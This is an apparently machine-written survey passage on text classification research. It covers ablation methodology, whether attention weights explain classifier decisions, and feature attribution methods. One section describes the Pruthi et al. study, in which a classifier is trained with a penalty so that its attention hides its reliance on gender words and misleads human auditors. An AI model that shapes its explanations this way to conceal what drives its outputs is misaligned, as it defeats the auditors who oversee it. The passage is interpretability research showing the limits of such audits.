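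Graphs may help more when labels are scarce. With 1% to 20% of the training labels, HeteGCN did better than the other methods, including logistic regression, on almost all of the datasets, although its graph included the test texts. Graphs may also help with long texts. *Connecting the Dots* (2023) reports that simple text graphs beat BERT and Longformer, a transformer built for long inputs, on longer documents. Scherp and colleagues read the same study as showing that graph networks don't beat a fine-tuned BERT on most datasets.

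The highest score on 20ng in Scherp and colleagues' survey also belongs to a graph-based model, MHGAT, which includes word positions in its graph. It reached 92.7%, compared with 87.2% for BERT-base. They couldn't verify this result because they had no access to the source code and couldn't reach the researchers who built the model.

### Architecture or training data?

Pretrained models are even harder to compare, because a new model is usually pretrained on new text. ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, outscored the older DeBERTaV3 on several benchmarks, but its makers didn't disclose its training text. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah therefore trained a French ModernBERT on the same 275 billion tokens as two existing French encoders, one with DeBERTaV3's design and one with RoBERTa's (*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, 2025). They tuned each model and averaged its accuracy over five seeds.

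| Design | Product reviews | Paraphrases | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95.1 | 92.0 | 81.8 |
| ModernBERT | 95.2 | 92.8 | 83.3 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 84.8 |

DeBERTaV3's design scored higher on all three tasks, even though ModernBERT had gone through the text about three times and the DeBERTaV3 model only once. The difference is clearest on inference. On paraphrases, the gap is 0.3 points, which is smaller than the variation between seeds. ModernBERT's main advantage is speed. It processed more than three times as many tokens as the DeBERTaV3 model in less than half the computing time.

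ModernBERT's published lead may therefore have come from its training data, though an experiment in French can't prove that for the English models. The results also don't show which part of DeBERTaV3's design explains its 1.5-point lead on inference. DeBERTaV3 handles a word's content and position separately when computing attention. It is also trained to detect words that another network has replaced, while ModernBERT is trained to predict hidden words. Either difference could explain the lead, or both could.

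Antoun and colleagues trained a second ModernBERT on a larger, more carefully filtered collection of French text. Its scores on these three tasks differed from the first model's by less than 0.4 points. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks may be too easy to show the benefit of better data.

The same problem affects comparisons between encoders and decoders, which are language models that read from left to right. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, addressed it with Ettin, a collection of paired encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair are the same size and were trained on the same text. The encoders did better at classification and the decoders at generating text. A 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, even after the decoder was trained further on the encoder's task of predicting hidden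 words.

Data and size therefore can't explain the encoders' advantage, but the models in each pair still differ in two ways. The encoder uses the words on both sides of each position and is trained to predict hidden words, while the decoder uses only the words to the left and is trained to predict the next one. A large decoder can still beat an encoder, as Šuppa and Kopčan's fine-tuned Qwen model did on most of their tasks.

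Removing the left-to-right restriction during fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will outperform BERT-base. Scherp and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that could attend in both directions reached a micro-F1 of 84.1 on the Web of Science papers, compared with 86.2 for BERT-base. To measure the restriction's effect, we would also need the same Llama model's score with the restriction in place.

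### What an ablation measures

An ablation removes or disables one part of a model to measure what that part contributes. Suppose a base model scores 80 alone, 84 with part A, 84 with part B and 85 with both. Adding either part to the base model raises the score by 4 points, but adding it to a model that already has the other part raises the score by only 1.

If parts A and B each add 4 points to a base model alone but only 5 together, a paper that adds each part separately to the base would credit them with 4 points each, or 8 in total. A paper that removes each part separately from the full model would credit them with 1 point each, because 3 of the 5 points are available from either part. Parts can also depend on each other. If A and B each add nothing alone but add 5 points together, removing either one lowers the score by 5 points, and the two losses add up to 10.

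One solution is to average a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. In the first example, A gets (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 points and so does B, which adds up to the full gain of 5. This average, called the Shapley value, is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show that we could drop either part and lose only one point. It also requires training every possible version of the model. A model with ten parts has 1,024 versions, and running each one with five seeds takes 5,120 training runs.

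Reimers and Gurevych compared networks that labelled the words of a sentence one by one with networks that labelled them jointly, using a final layer called a conditional random field (CRF). Adding more recurrent layers helped much more in the networks without a CRF, so the benefits of the two parts overlapped. Likewise, Yang and colleagues gained 1.2 points by using learned attention weights instead of equal ones, but that figure applies only with the rest of the network as they built it.

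An ablation can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the removed part's function. Galke and Scherp removed BERT's position vectors before fine-tuning, which left it with no information about word order. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on both the original texts and shuffled versions.

| Model | 20ng | R8 | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.2 | 98.0 | 71.5 | 86.6 |
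| BERT-base without position vectors | 81.5 | 97.4 | 65.2 | 80.4 |
| BERT-base with shuffled texts added | 86.5 | 98.1 | 70.9 | 86.2 |
| WideMLP (bag of words) | 83.3 | 97.3 | 64.0 | 76.7 |

Removing the position vectors lowers BERT's score by about six points on 20ng, ohsumed and MR, but this drop is a poor estimate of what word order contributes. On 20ng, BERT without position vectors does worse than WideMLP, which doesn't use word order either, so something other than the loss of word order must be hurting it. BERT's layers learned to work with position vectors during pretraining, and a short period of fine-tuning may not be enough for them to adjust. The similar drops therefore don't show that word order matters as much for topics as for sentiment.

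### What a sound attribution needs

To credit a gain to one part, researchers need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in that part. Both should use the same pretraining text and labelled examples, and if the part affects pretraining, both should be pretrained from scratch. Researchers should also tune each version separately, with the same number of tries, because the best learning rate for the full model may be bad for the version without the part. DistilBERT's scores on ohsumed show that a slightly wrong learning rate alone can produce an apparent gain of 2.6 points.

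The number of runs should depend on the size of the effect. BERT-base's scores on ohsumed have a standard deviation of about half a point between seeds. With that much variation, five or six runs of each version are enough to detect a one-point effect about 80% of the time. Detecting a half-point effect as reliably takes about twenty runs of each. The test set also has to be large enough to detect an effect of that size.

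If a model has several new parts, researchers should at least report how much each part improves the base model when added alone and how much the full model loses when that part is removed. A single number can describe a part's contribution reasonably well if the two figures are close, but not if they are as far apart as 4 and 1.

It also helps to test a part in many different models, because a consistent gain across them is much stronger evidence than a gain in one carefully tuned network. Reimers and Gurevych generated hundreds of random network configurations and trained each one with and without a CRF. On the name-finding task, the CRF version scored higher in 90.5% of 232 configurations, with a median advantage of 0.66 points.

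They also tested the CRF on event detection, where it should not have helped. A CRF takes into account how neighbouring labels depend on each other, which is useful for names that span several words. In event detection, the label usually applies to a single word, so there is almost no such dependence, and the CRF version won in only 38.1% of configurations. Researchers could similarly test a component meant to capture word order by training and testing the model with and without it on scrambled texts and checking whether the advantage disappears.

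## Do attention weights explain a classifier's decision?

A network with attention computes a weight for every word when it classifies a text, so obtaining the weights takes no extra computation. Researchers have often highlighted the words with the highest weights and presented them as the reasons for a prediction, as Yang and colleagues did with "delicious" and "terrible". Since 2019 they have argued about whether this is justified.

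In most of the classifiers they argued about, a recurrent encoder turns a text of T words into vectors h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>T</sub>. The attention layer computes a score for each vector, usually e<sub>t</sub> = v · tanh(W h<sub>t</sub> + b) with learned v, W and b, and converts the scores into weights:

α<sub>t</sub> = exp(e<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(e<sub>s</sub>)

This conversion, called softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. The network averages the vectors using these weights, and an output layer with learned weights θ turns the average into a score for the label:

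score = θ · Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub> h<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub> (θ · h<sub>t</sub>)

Each position contributes its attention weight times its output value, θ · h<sub>t</sub>. The output value determines which label the position favours and how strongly, but a map of attention weights doesn't show it.

Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if its score is above zero, and computes these numbers for "Predictable but fun":

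| Word | Attention weight | Output value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| predictable | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |
| fun | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

The total is −0.33, so the classifier classifies the review as negative. "But" gets 70% of the attention and contributes the least to the total, while "predictable" gets 20% and determines the outcome. Attention weights are never negative, so they also can't show that "fun" counted against the prediction.

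These numbers are invented. In a trained network the weights might match the contributions much better, so we have to measure how well they match.

### Agreement with other measures

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposes that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

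To test the first property, "Attention Is Not Explanation" compares attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the other is the change in output when the word is left out. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In our example, attention ranks the words "but", "predictable", "fun", and the size of the contributions ranks them "predictable", "fun", "but". The rankings agree on one pair out of three, so tau is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

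The table gives the average tau between attention and gradients. Each range covers the two labels of a dataset. Here 20 Newsgroups contains only posts about baseball and hockey, and Diabetes consists of hospital discharge summaries.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
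| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |

A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of word pairs, and a tau of 0.1 means they agree on 55%, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much higher with the averaging encoder, which processes each word separately. In a recurrent encoder, every word can influence the other words' vectors. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing lowers agreement, because the network assigns weights to the mixed vectors but people read them as weights on single words.

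Gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, with tau typically 0.2 to 0.25 higher. Tau counts every pair of words, and most words in a review hardly matter, so their order may be mostly noise, but that noise should affect all of these comparisons. Attention might still pick out the same few top words as the other measures, and this test can't show whether it does. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a true record of importance.

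### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second property, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times, left the encoder's vectors unchanged, and took the median change in output. In one negative film review, where "waste" stood out in the attention map, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every dataset had texts in which one word had a very high weight, but shuffling the weights barely changed the prediction.

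They then searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the classifier's output by at most 0.01. For the film review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead of "waste".

Such a search often succeeds because many sets of weights can give the same score. In our example, the weights 0, 0.466 and 0.534 also give a score of −0.33, although "but" now gets no attention. The weights must add up to 1 and reproduce the score, so only one of the three can vary freely. In a review of 179 words, the average length in the IMDb data, 177 can, as long as no weight is negative.

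The main exception was the Diabetes dataset. When the network predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search mostly failed to find very different weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes and the network needs to give them weight.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second test. The component that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights, text by text, with numbers that no trained network had produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one.

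This second objection is correct, since the network in our example did use the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, even if other weights would also have given −0.33. But its use of those weights doesn't show which word made the review negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether these datasets require attention in the first place. They trained the same network with all the weights fixed to be equal and compared F1 scores:

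| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Anemia (hospital summaries) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |

They dropped the two news datasets from the rest of their study because a network that hardly needs attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On Diabetes, the dataset where equal weights reduced performance the most, Jain and Wallace had also found that changing the weights changed the prediction. However, a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the original network made no use of its attention weights, because the network with equal weights was trained separately and may have learned to compensate.

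Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and then averages the results, using weights from one of four sources. The "adversarial" weights came from a second recurrent network, which they had trained to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible.

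| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the original network's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words predict the label. The adversarial weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb but as well as the original ones on Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to a few telltale words that the adversarial network can't easily predict the label without, which kept its weights closer to the original ones. But they were only slightly closer. The average distance from the original weights was about 0.58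 on Anemia and more than 0.61 on the other datasets, on a measure with a maximum of 0.69.

Attention weights can be useful to another network without being faithful. On IMDb, the adversarial network had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original's, but its attention weights were nearly useless as a guide to the words. A high F1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's attention weights highlight the right words. On Diabetes, changing the attention weights by that much lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, which again suggests that attention is harder to change where the task depends on it.

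The adversary and the original network may work differently, so the adversary also doesn't prove that attention misdescribes the original network. That argument assumes that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified as an unsafe assumption.

### Deleting what gets the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more direct test. In trained classifiers modelled on Yang and colleagues' network, they set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their datasets were questions sorted by topic and reviews sorted by rating, with five or ten labels.

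In networks whose last attention layer weighs sentences, Serrano and Smith deleted either the most attended sentence or a random other one. In roughly 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the predicted label. This may be because a text can contain several sentences that are each enough to identify its topic. They still found the result surprising, because the attention layer typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh.

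They then deleted items in ranked order until the label changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. In our example, deleting "but" first gives a score of (−0.6 + 0.2) / 0.3 = −1.33, which is still negative, so "predictable" must be deleted too before the label changes. Deleting "predictable" first changes the label immediately, because the score becomes (0.07 + 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.34.

Deleting attention weights from largest to smallest usually changed the classifier's label sooner than deleting them at random. Deleting them in an order based on gradients, which take into account how each weight affects the decision, worked better still. For every network with an encoder, the gradient order changed the label sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

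The encoder made a large difference. In recurrent networks that weigh single words, the label often stayed the same until most of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only two neighbours on each side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. As in the correlation results, attention is a reasonable guide to which words matter as long as each vector contains only one word.

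When Serrano and Smith deleted single items, they measured changes in the probabilities as well as in the label. This can detect smaller effects than deleting items until the label changes. Deleting the most attended item usually changed the probabilities more than deleting a random one, but often only slightly more, even when its attention weight was much higher.

### Hiding a word from the attention map

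Someone who controls the training can make attention actively misleading. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of words that a classifier shouldn't appear to use and added a penalty to its training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when A is 0 and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

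Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent network to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and of the male physicians who weren't surgeons, so that words like "she" and "Mr" helped predict the occupation. The network's accuracy was 96.4%, and 50.3% of its attention was on these words. Without them, its accuracy was 93.3%. When training included a penalty for attention to these words, they received only 0.08% of the attention, but accuracy was still 96.4%.

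Part of the explanation is that a recurrent encoder can carry information from a forbidden word to its neighbours. In a simpler task, identifying a person's gender from pronouns, the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, and the recurrent network still got more than 99% right. A network without an encoder fell to about 50%, because it could not carry information between words. It had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small weights. In our example, "predictable" would still contribute −0.6 with an attention weight of 0.002 if its output value were −300.

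BERT's attention was just as easy to manipulate. In one task, the researchers attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and trained the model not to attend to the review. They also kept the two parts from exchanging information before the classification marker combined them. Attention on the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.001%, even in the attention head that gave it the most, but BERT's accuracy barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.2%. BERT could only have guessed without the review, so it must still have been using it. The smaller networks lost accuracy on this task, and the recurrent one fell from 76.9% to 61.0%.

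Three graduate students then looked at biographies highlighted according to attention weights and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although both networks relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the original ones (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). The study had only three participants, but they agreed almost perfectly.

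An auditor who receives a finished classifier therefore can't rule out bias in it by looking at its attention weights. None of this suggests that ordinary training hides words in the same way.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain a prediction. They observe that most studies that do so aim to show a model's developer which words mattered. Other methods were designed for that purpose. They follow the whole calculation from the words to the output, and many need little more computing than attention does. Researchers had even been judging attention by its agreement with one of these methods, gradients, which they could have used instead.

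Bastings and Filippova also report the objection that classifying single texts may be the wrong task for testing attention. Translation depends on attention much more. When Pruthi and colleagues gave a translation network equal attention weights, its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 18.5. Findings about classifiers with one attention layer may therefore not apply to models that rely more on it.

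### Many heads and layers

A transformer is such a model, but its attention is also harder to read. Each attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position s gives to position t is

α<sub>st</sub> = exp(q<sub>s</sub> · k<sub>t</sub> / √d) / Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(q<sub>s</sub> · k<sub>u</sub> / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output at position s is then Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>st</sub> v<sub>t</sub>. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so for a text of 200 tokens it computes 144 × 200 × 200, or 5.76 million, attention weights. To get one number per token, researchers usually keep only the weights from the classification marker and combine the heads, by taking either the average or the maximum.

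An auditor's conclusion can depend on whether they average attention over the heads or look at each head separately. Before any manipulation, the BERT classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained on the biographies gave gender words 13.9% of the marker's attention on average over the heads, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most. An auditor who looked only at the average might find little cause for concern.

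Information from different tokens also gets mixed more than it would in a network with a single attention layer. By the last layer, the vector at "predictable" has taken in information from the whole text eleven times. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so a token's information can reach later layers without being reflected in any attention weight.

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention from many positions regardless of their meaning. In language models they are often the first token or a special marker. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found one by accident while measuring how attention declines with distance. In a small LLaMA model, tokens exactly 100 positions back appeared to receive 3.7 times as much attention as tokens five positions back.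 They attribute this to the start of the text, which happened to fall at that distance in their samples.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two very different reasons why a head may put nearly all its weight on one token, called a sink. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. But it can produce an output close to zero if the sink's value vector is close to zero. Other sinks have value vectors of normal length, and the head copies much the same content from them to every position.

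Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in transformers trained on images. In the first kind, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length. Replacing it with zero made little difference, but blocking attention to the sink disrupted the model. The weight then has to go to other tokens, which do contribute something. They didn't run these experiments on text classifiers, though attention weights must add up to 1 there too.

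Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector removes one source of error, because an attention sink with a large weight but a near-zero value vector no longer looks important. The product still doesn't show which label a token makes more likely, since that depends on the direction of the value vector and on how the later layers process it.

### What can theory prove?

With only one layer, it is possible to work out exactly what attention leaves out. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a transformer classifier with a single attention layer and a linear output. They compared its attention weights with gradients and with LIME, a method that removes random words from a text and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. With one head, we can write u<sub>t</sub> for a token's output value and ū for the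 attention-weighted average of all the output values. Their results then take this form:

| Explanation | Score of token t |
|---|---|
| Attention | α<sub>t</sub> |
| Gradient | α<sub>t</sub> [a + (u<sub>t</sub> − ū) b] |
| LIME (approximately) | 1.5 × (α<sub>t</sub> u<sub>t</sub> − the same product for a placeholder token) |

The vectors a and b are the same for every token in the text. In a token's gradient, a describes how a change to the token would affect its output value, and the term with b describes how that change would shift the attention. Researchers then reduce each token's gradient to a single number.

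In our three-word example, LIME's score is close to each word's contribution. If the placeholder contributed nothing, the formula would give "but" 0.105, "predictable" −0.9 and "fun" 0.3. This is only an illustration, because the approximation is meant for long texts in which no word repeats. A token whose output value is zero contributes nothing, however much attention it gets. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME can give more useful insights than attention, because attention doesn't account for the output layer and is always positive.

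Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about a similar model in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*. In their model, a word with vector E has an attention weight proportional to exp(p · E), where p is the vector of the classification marker, and an output value of v · E, where v is a fixed output vector.

They first proved that a single training step moves each word's vector along v by an amount proportional to the word's signed frequency. The signed frequency is the word's count in positive texts minus its count in negative texts, divided by the total number of words. For example, a word that occurs 30 times in positive texts and 10 times in negative texts, in a collection of 10,000 words, has a signed frequency of 0.002.

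They then trained p with the word vectors fixed, assuming that every text contains exactly one telltale word, which occurs with only one label, and that all other words are equally common under both labels. If the direction of p converges, the telltale word in each text gets the highest attention weight. A further condition ensures that no irrelevant word ties with it.

Film and Yelp reviews don't satisfy these assumptions, yet networks that Wu and colleagues trained on them behaved similarly, even with a second attention layer. The more strongly a word was associated with either label, the more attention it tended to get. Its output value also tracked the strength of this association, but the sign of that value matched the label the word was associated with.

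The two results are compatible. A word's contribution is its attention weight times its output value. Wu and colleagues show that training tends to increase the weight of words that predict a label, and Lopardo and colleagues show what we miss if we look only at the weight. We miss little when a text has only one predictive word, because the predicted label shows which way that word counted. But if a review contains both "predictable" and "fun", a network trained in this way may give both words high weights, and the weights don't show that one counts against the film and the other in its favor.

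The proof also helps explain why, in the earlier experiments, attention agreed best with gradients and with the effects of deletion in networks without an encoder. Those networks, like the one-layer model in the proof, don't mix the words before attention weighs them. Even for such models, the proof doesn't guarantee sensible highlights. Wu and colleagues removed very common words such as "but" from the reviews before training, so their experiments didn't measure how much attention those words would have drawn. A dataset cue such as "horror" also predicts the label, so it will attract attention too.

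### Testing attention by changing it

Dangal and Shakya tested whether attention causes the behavior it seems to explain, using four language models rather than classifiers. Earlier work had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of the preceding text. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention scores of all these tokens before the softmax, which raised the attention they received by 16% to 24%.

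GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models didn't get significantly better at using the preceding text. OPT improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. The larger LLaMA got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information their vectors contain, and that the amount of attention they receive mostly describes what the model does rather than causing its performance.

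The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Training has already adjusted the attention to make the model's predictions as good as possible, so we should expect a moderate change in any direction to help little, even if attention is essential. The experiment also confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more.

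Switching off whole attention heads is more informative. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this work and recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses and switching heads off (ablation) to test them. Pham and colleagues used attention maps to find 15 heads in RoBERTa that link similar words in QNLI's questions and passages, then disabled those heads and found that the classifier relies on them, which the maps alone couldn't have shown.

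### Reasonable uses

In a network with a single attention layer, a linear output and no encoder, multiplying each word's attention weight by its output value explains the score exactly, because the resulting contributions add up to the score, as in our three-word example. This takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to show the weights without the output values in such a network. With a recurrent encoder, the contributions still add up to the score, but each one belongs to a position in the text rather than to a single word.

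Attention weights averaged over a whole dataset are somewhat safer to interpret than highlights in a single text. Yang and colleagues found that the weight of "good" rises with the star rating, which shows that their network treats the word differently in different contexts. This holds even if "good" isn't the reason for any particular prediction.

Attention can also help readers who don't need a faithful account of the model. Bastings and Filippova mention a study in which people finished a task faster with attention highlights than with random ones. The study's network learned its attention weights with human supervision, so the highlights may have helped because they resembled what a person would have marked.

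## Are other ways of scoring words more faithful?

Feature attribution methods score each word of a text for its influence on one prediction. Several do better than attention on most tests of faithfulness, but they often score the same words differently, and the best one depends on the classifier and the test.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four scoring methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer couldn't tell from these scores whether the classifier relies on names.

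### Five ways to score "not bad"

Methods can disagree like this even if nobody has made a mistake. Take the two-word review "Not bad" and an invented classifier that calls a review positive if its score is above zero. Let n and b be the amounts of "not" and "bad" in the text, from 0 (zeros in place of the word's vector) to 1 (the full vector). The score is

f(n, b) = b × (3 × min(1, 2n) − 2)

"Not bad" scores 1, "bad" alone scores −2, and "not" alone and a blank text both score 0. "Not" reverses the effect of "bad", and half of the vector for "not" is enough to reverse it completely.

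Leave-one-out deletes one word and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Deleting "not" lowers the score from 1 to −2, so "not" gets 3. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 1 to 0, so "bad" gets 1.

Gradient times input scores words without deleting any. It multiplies each number in a word's vector by its gradient and adds up the products, which gives the rate at which the output changes as we scale the vector up or down. "Not" gets 0, because slightly more or less of it doesn't change the output when n is near 1. "Bad" gets 3 − 2 = 1. Some researchers instead use the length of the gradient vector, called the gradient norm. It is never negative, so it can't show which label a word supports.

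A score of 0 for "not" is awkward, because the review would be negative without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to avoid this problem. Their method starts from a baseline x′, such as a blank text, gradually fades in the real text x, and averages the gradients along the way:

IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

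In our example, n and b both equal α at every point. The gradient for "not" is 6α until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.75. The gradient for "bad" is 3 × min(1, 2α) − 2, which averages 0.25. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the review and the blank text. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients:

Σ<sub>i</sub> IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

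LIME fits its linear model to versions of the text with words removed, giving more weight to those closer to the original. Our review has only four versions. Suppose the full review gets weight 1, each single word 1/2 and the blank text 1/4. The best linear fit is then −4/3 + 2n + 0b, so "not" scores 2 and "bad" scores 0.

As with the parts of a model, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added, taken over all orders of adding the words. If "not" is added first, the score stays the same, and "bad" then raises it by 1. If "bad" is added first, the score falls by 2, and "not" then raises it by 3. The averages are 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". Leaving out different words from a 20-word text gives more than a million versions, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the values from a sample.

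| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 |

"Bad" counts for the positive label, against it or not at all, depending on the method. Leave-one-out gives it a positive score because the classifier rates the review as more positive with "not bad" than with "not" alone. The Shapley value also takes into account that "bad" lowers that rating when "not" is absent.

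Mathematical requirements narrow the choice but don't settle it. Shapley values and integrated gradients both have the completeness property, yet they can score the same inputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>), with both inputs starting at 0 and rising to x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x<sub>1</sub>, while Shapley values split it equally, and they consider it somewhat subjective which is better. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients were unique. The paper gives sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meet, but somebody who prefers Shapley values can reject one of the requirements.

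### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Researchers can also reverse a deletion test by keeping only the top-scoring words and checking whether the prediction survives. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned both tests into standard measures:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Here r is the set of top-scoring words, and p is the model's probability for the label it predicted from the full text x. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Each score is an average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so that it doesn't depend on one cut-off. The table gives results on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI, for classifiers that combine BERT with a recurrent network and attention.

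| Scores | Reviews, comprehensiveness | Reviews, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |

Gradients beat attention in comprehensiveness on all seven ERASER datasets, and LIME beat both on six. But attention beat gradients in sufficiency on five of the seven. LIME may have an unfair advantage, because both it and the test work by deleting words.

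Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a model gives "Superb, wonderful, not dull" a 95% chance of being positive. "Superb" alone gets 90%, and deleting it also leaves 90%, because "wonderful" remains. "Not" alone gets 50%, and deleting it leaves 60%. So "superb" is the better one-word explanation by sufficiency, but "not" is better by comprehensiveness.

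Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between either of them and infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output when the input changes. They argue that asking for a faithful explanation doesn't specify which changes to the input should count, and that this has to depend on what the explanation is for.

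### Texts unlike the training data

A more basic objection to deletion tests is that a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may fall because the text is strange, whether or not the missing words mattered. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose we fine-tune BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explain a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The model wasn't trained to classify that token, so the explanation depends largely on factors such as the random starting weights.

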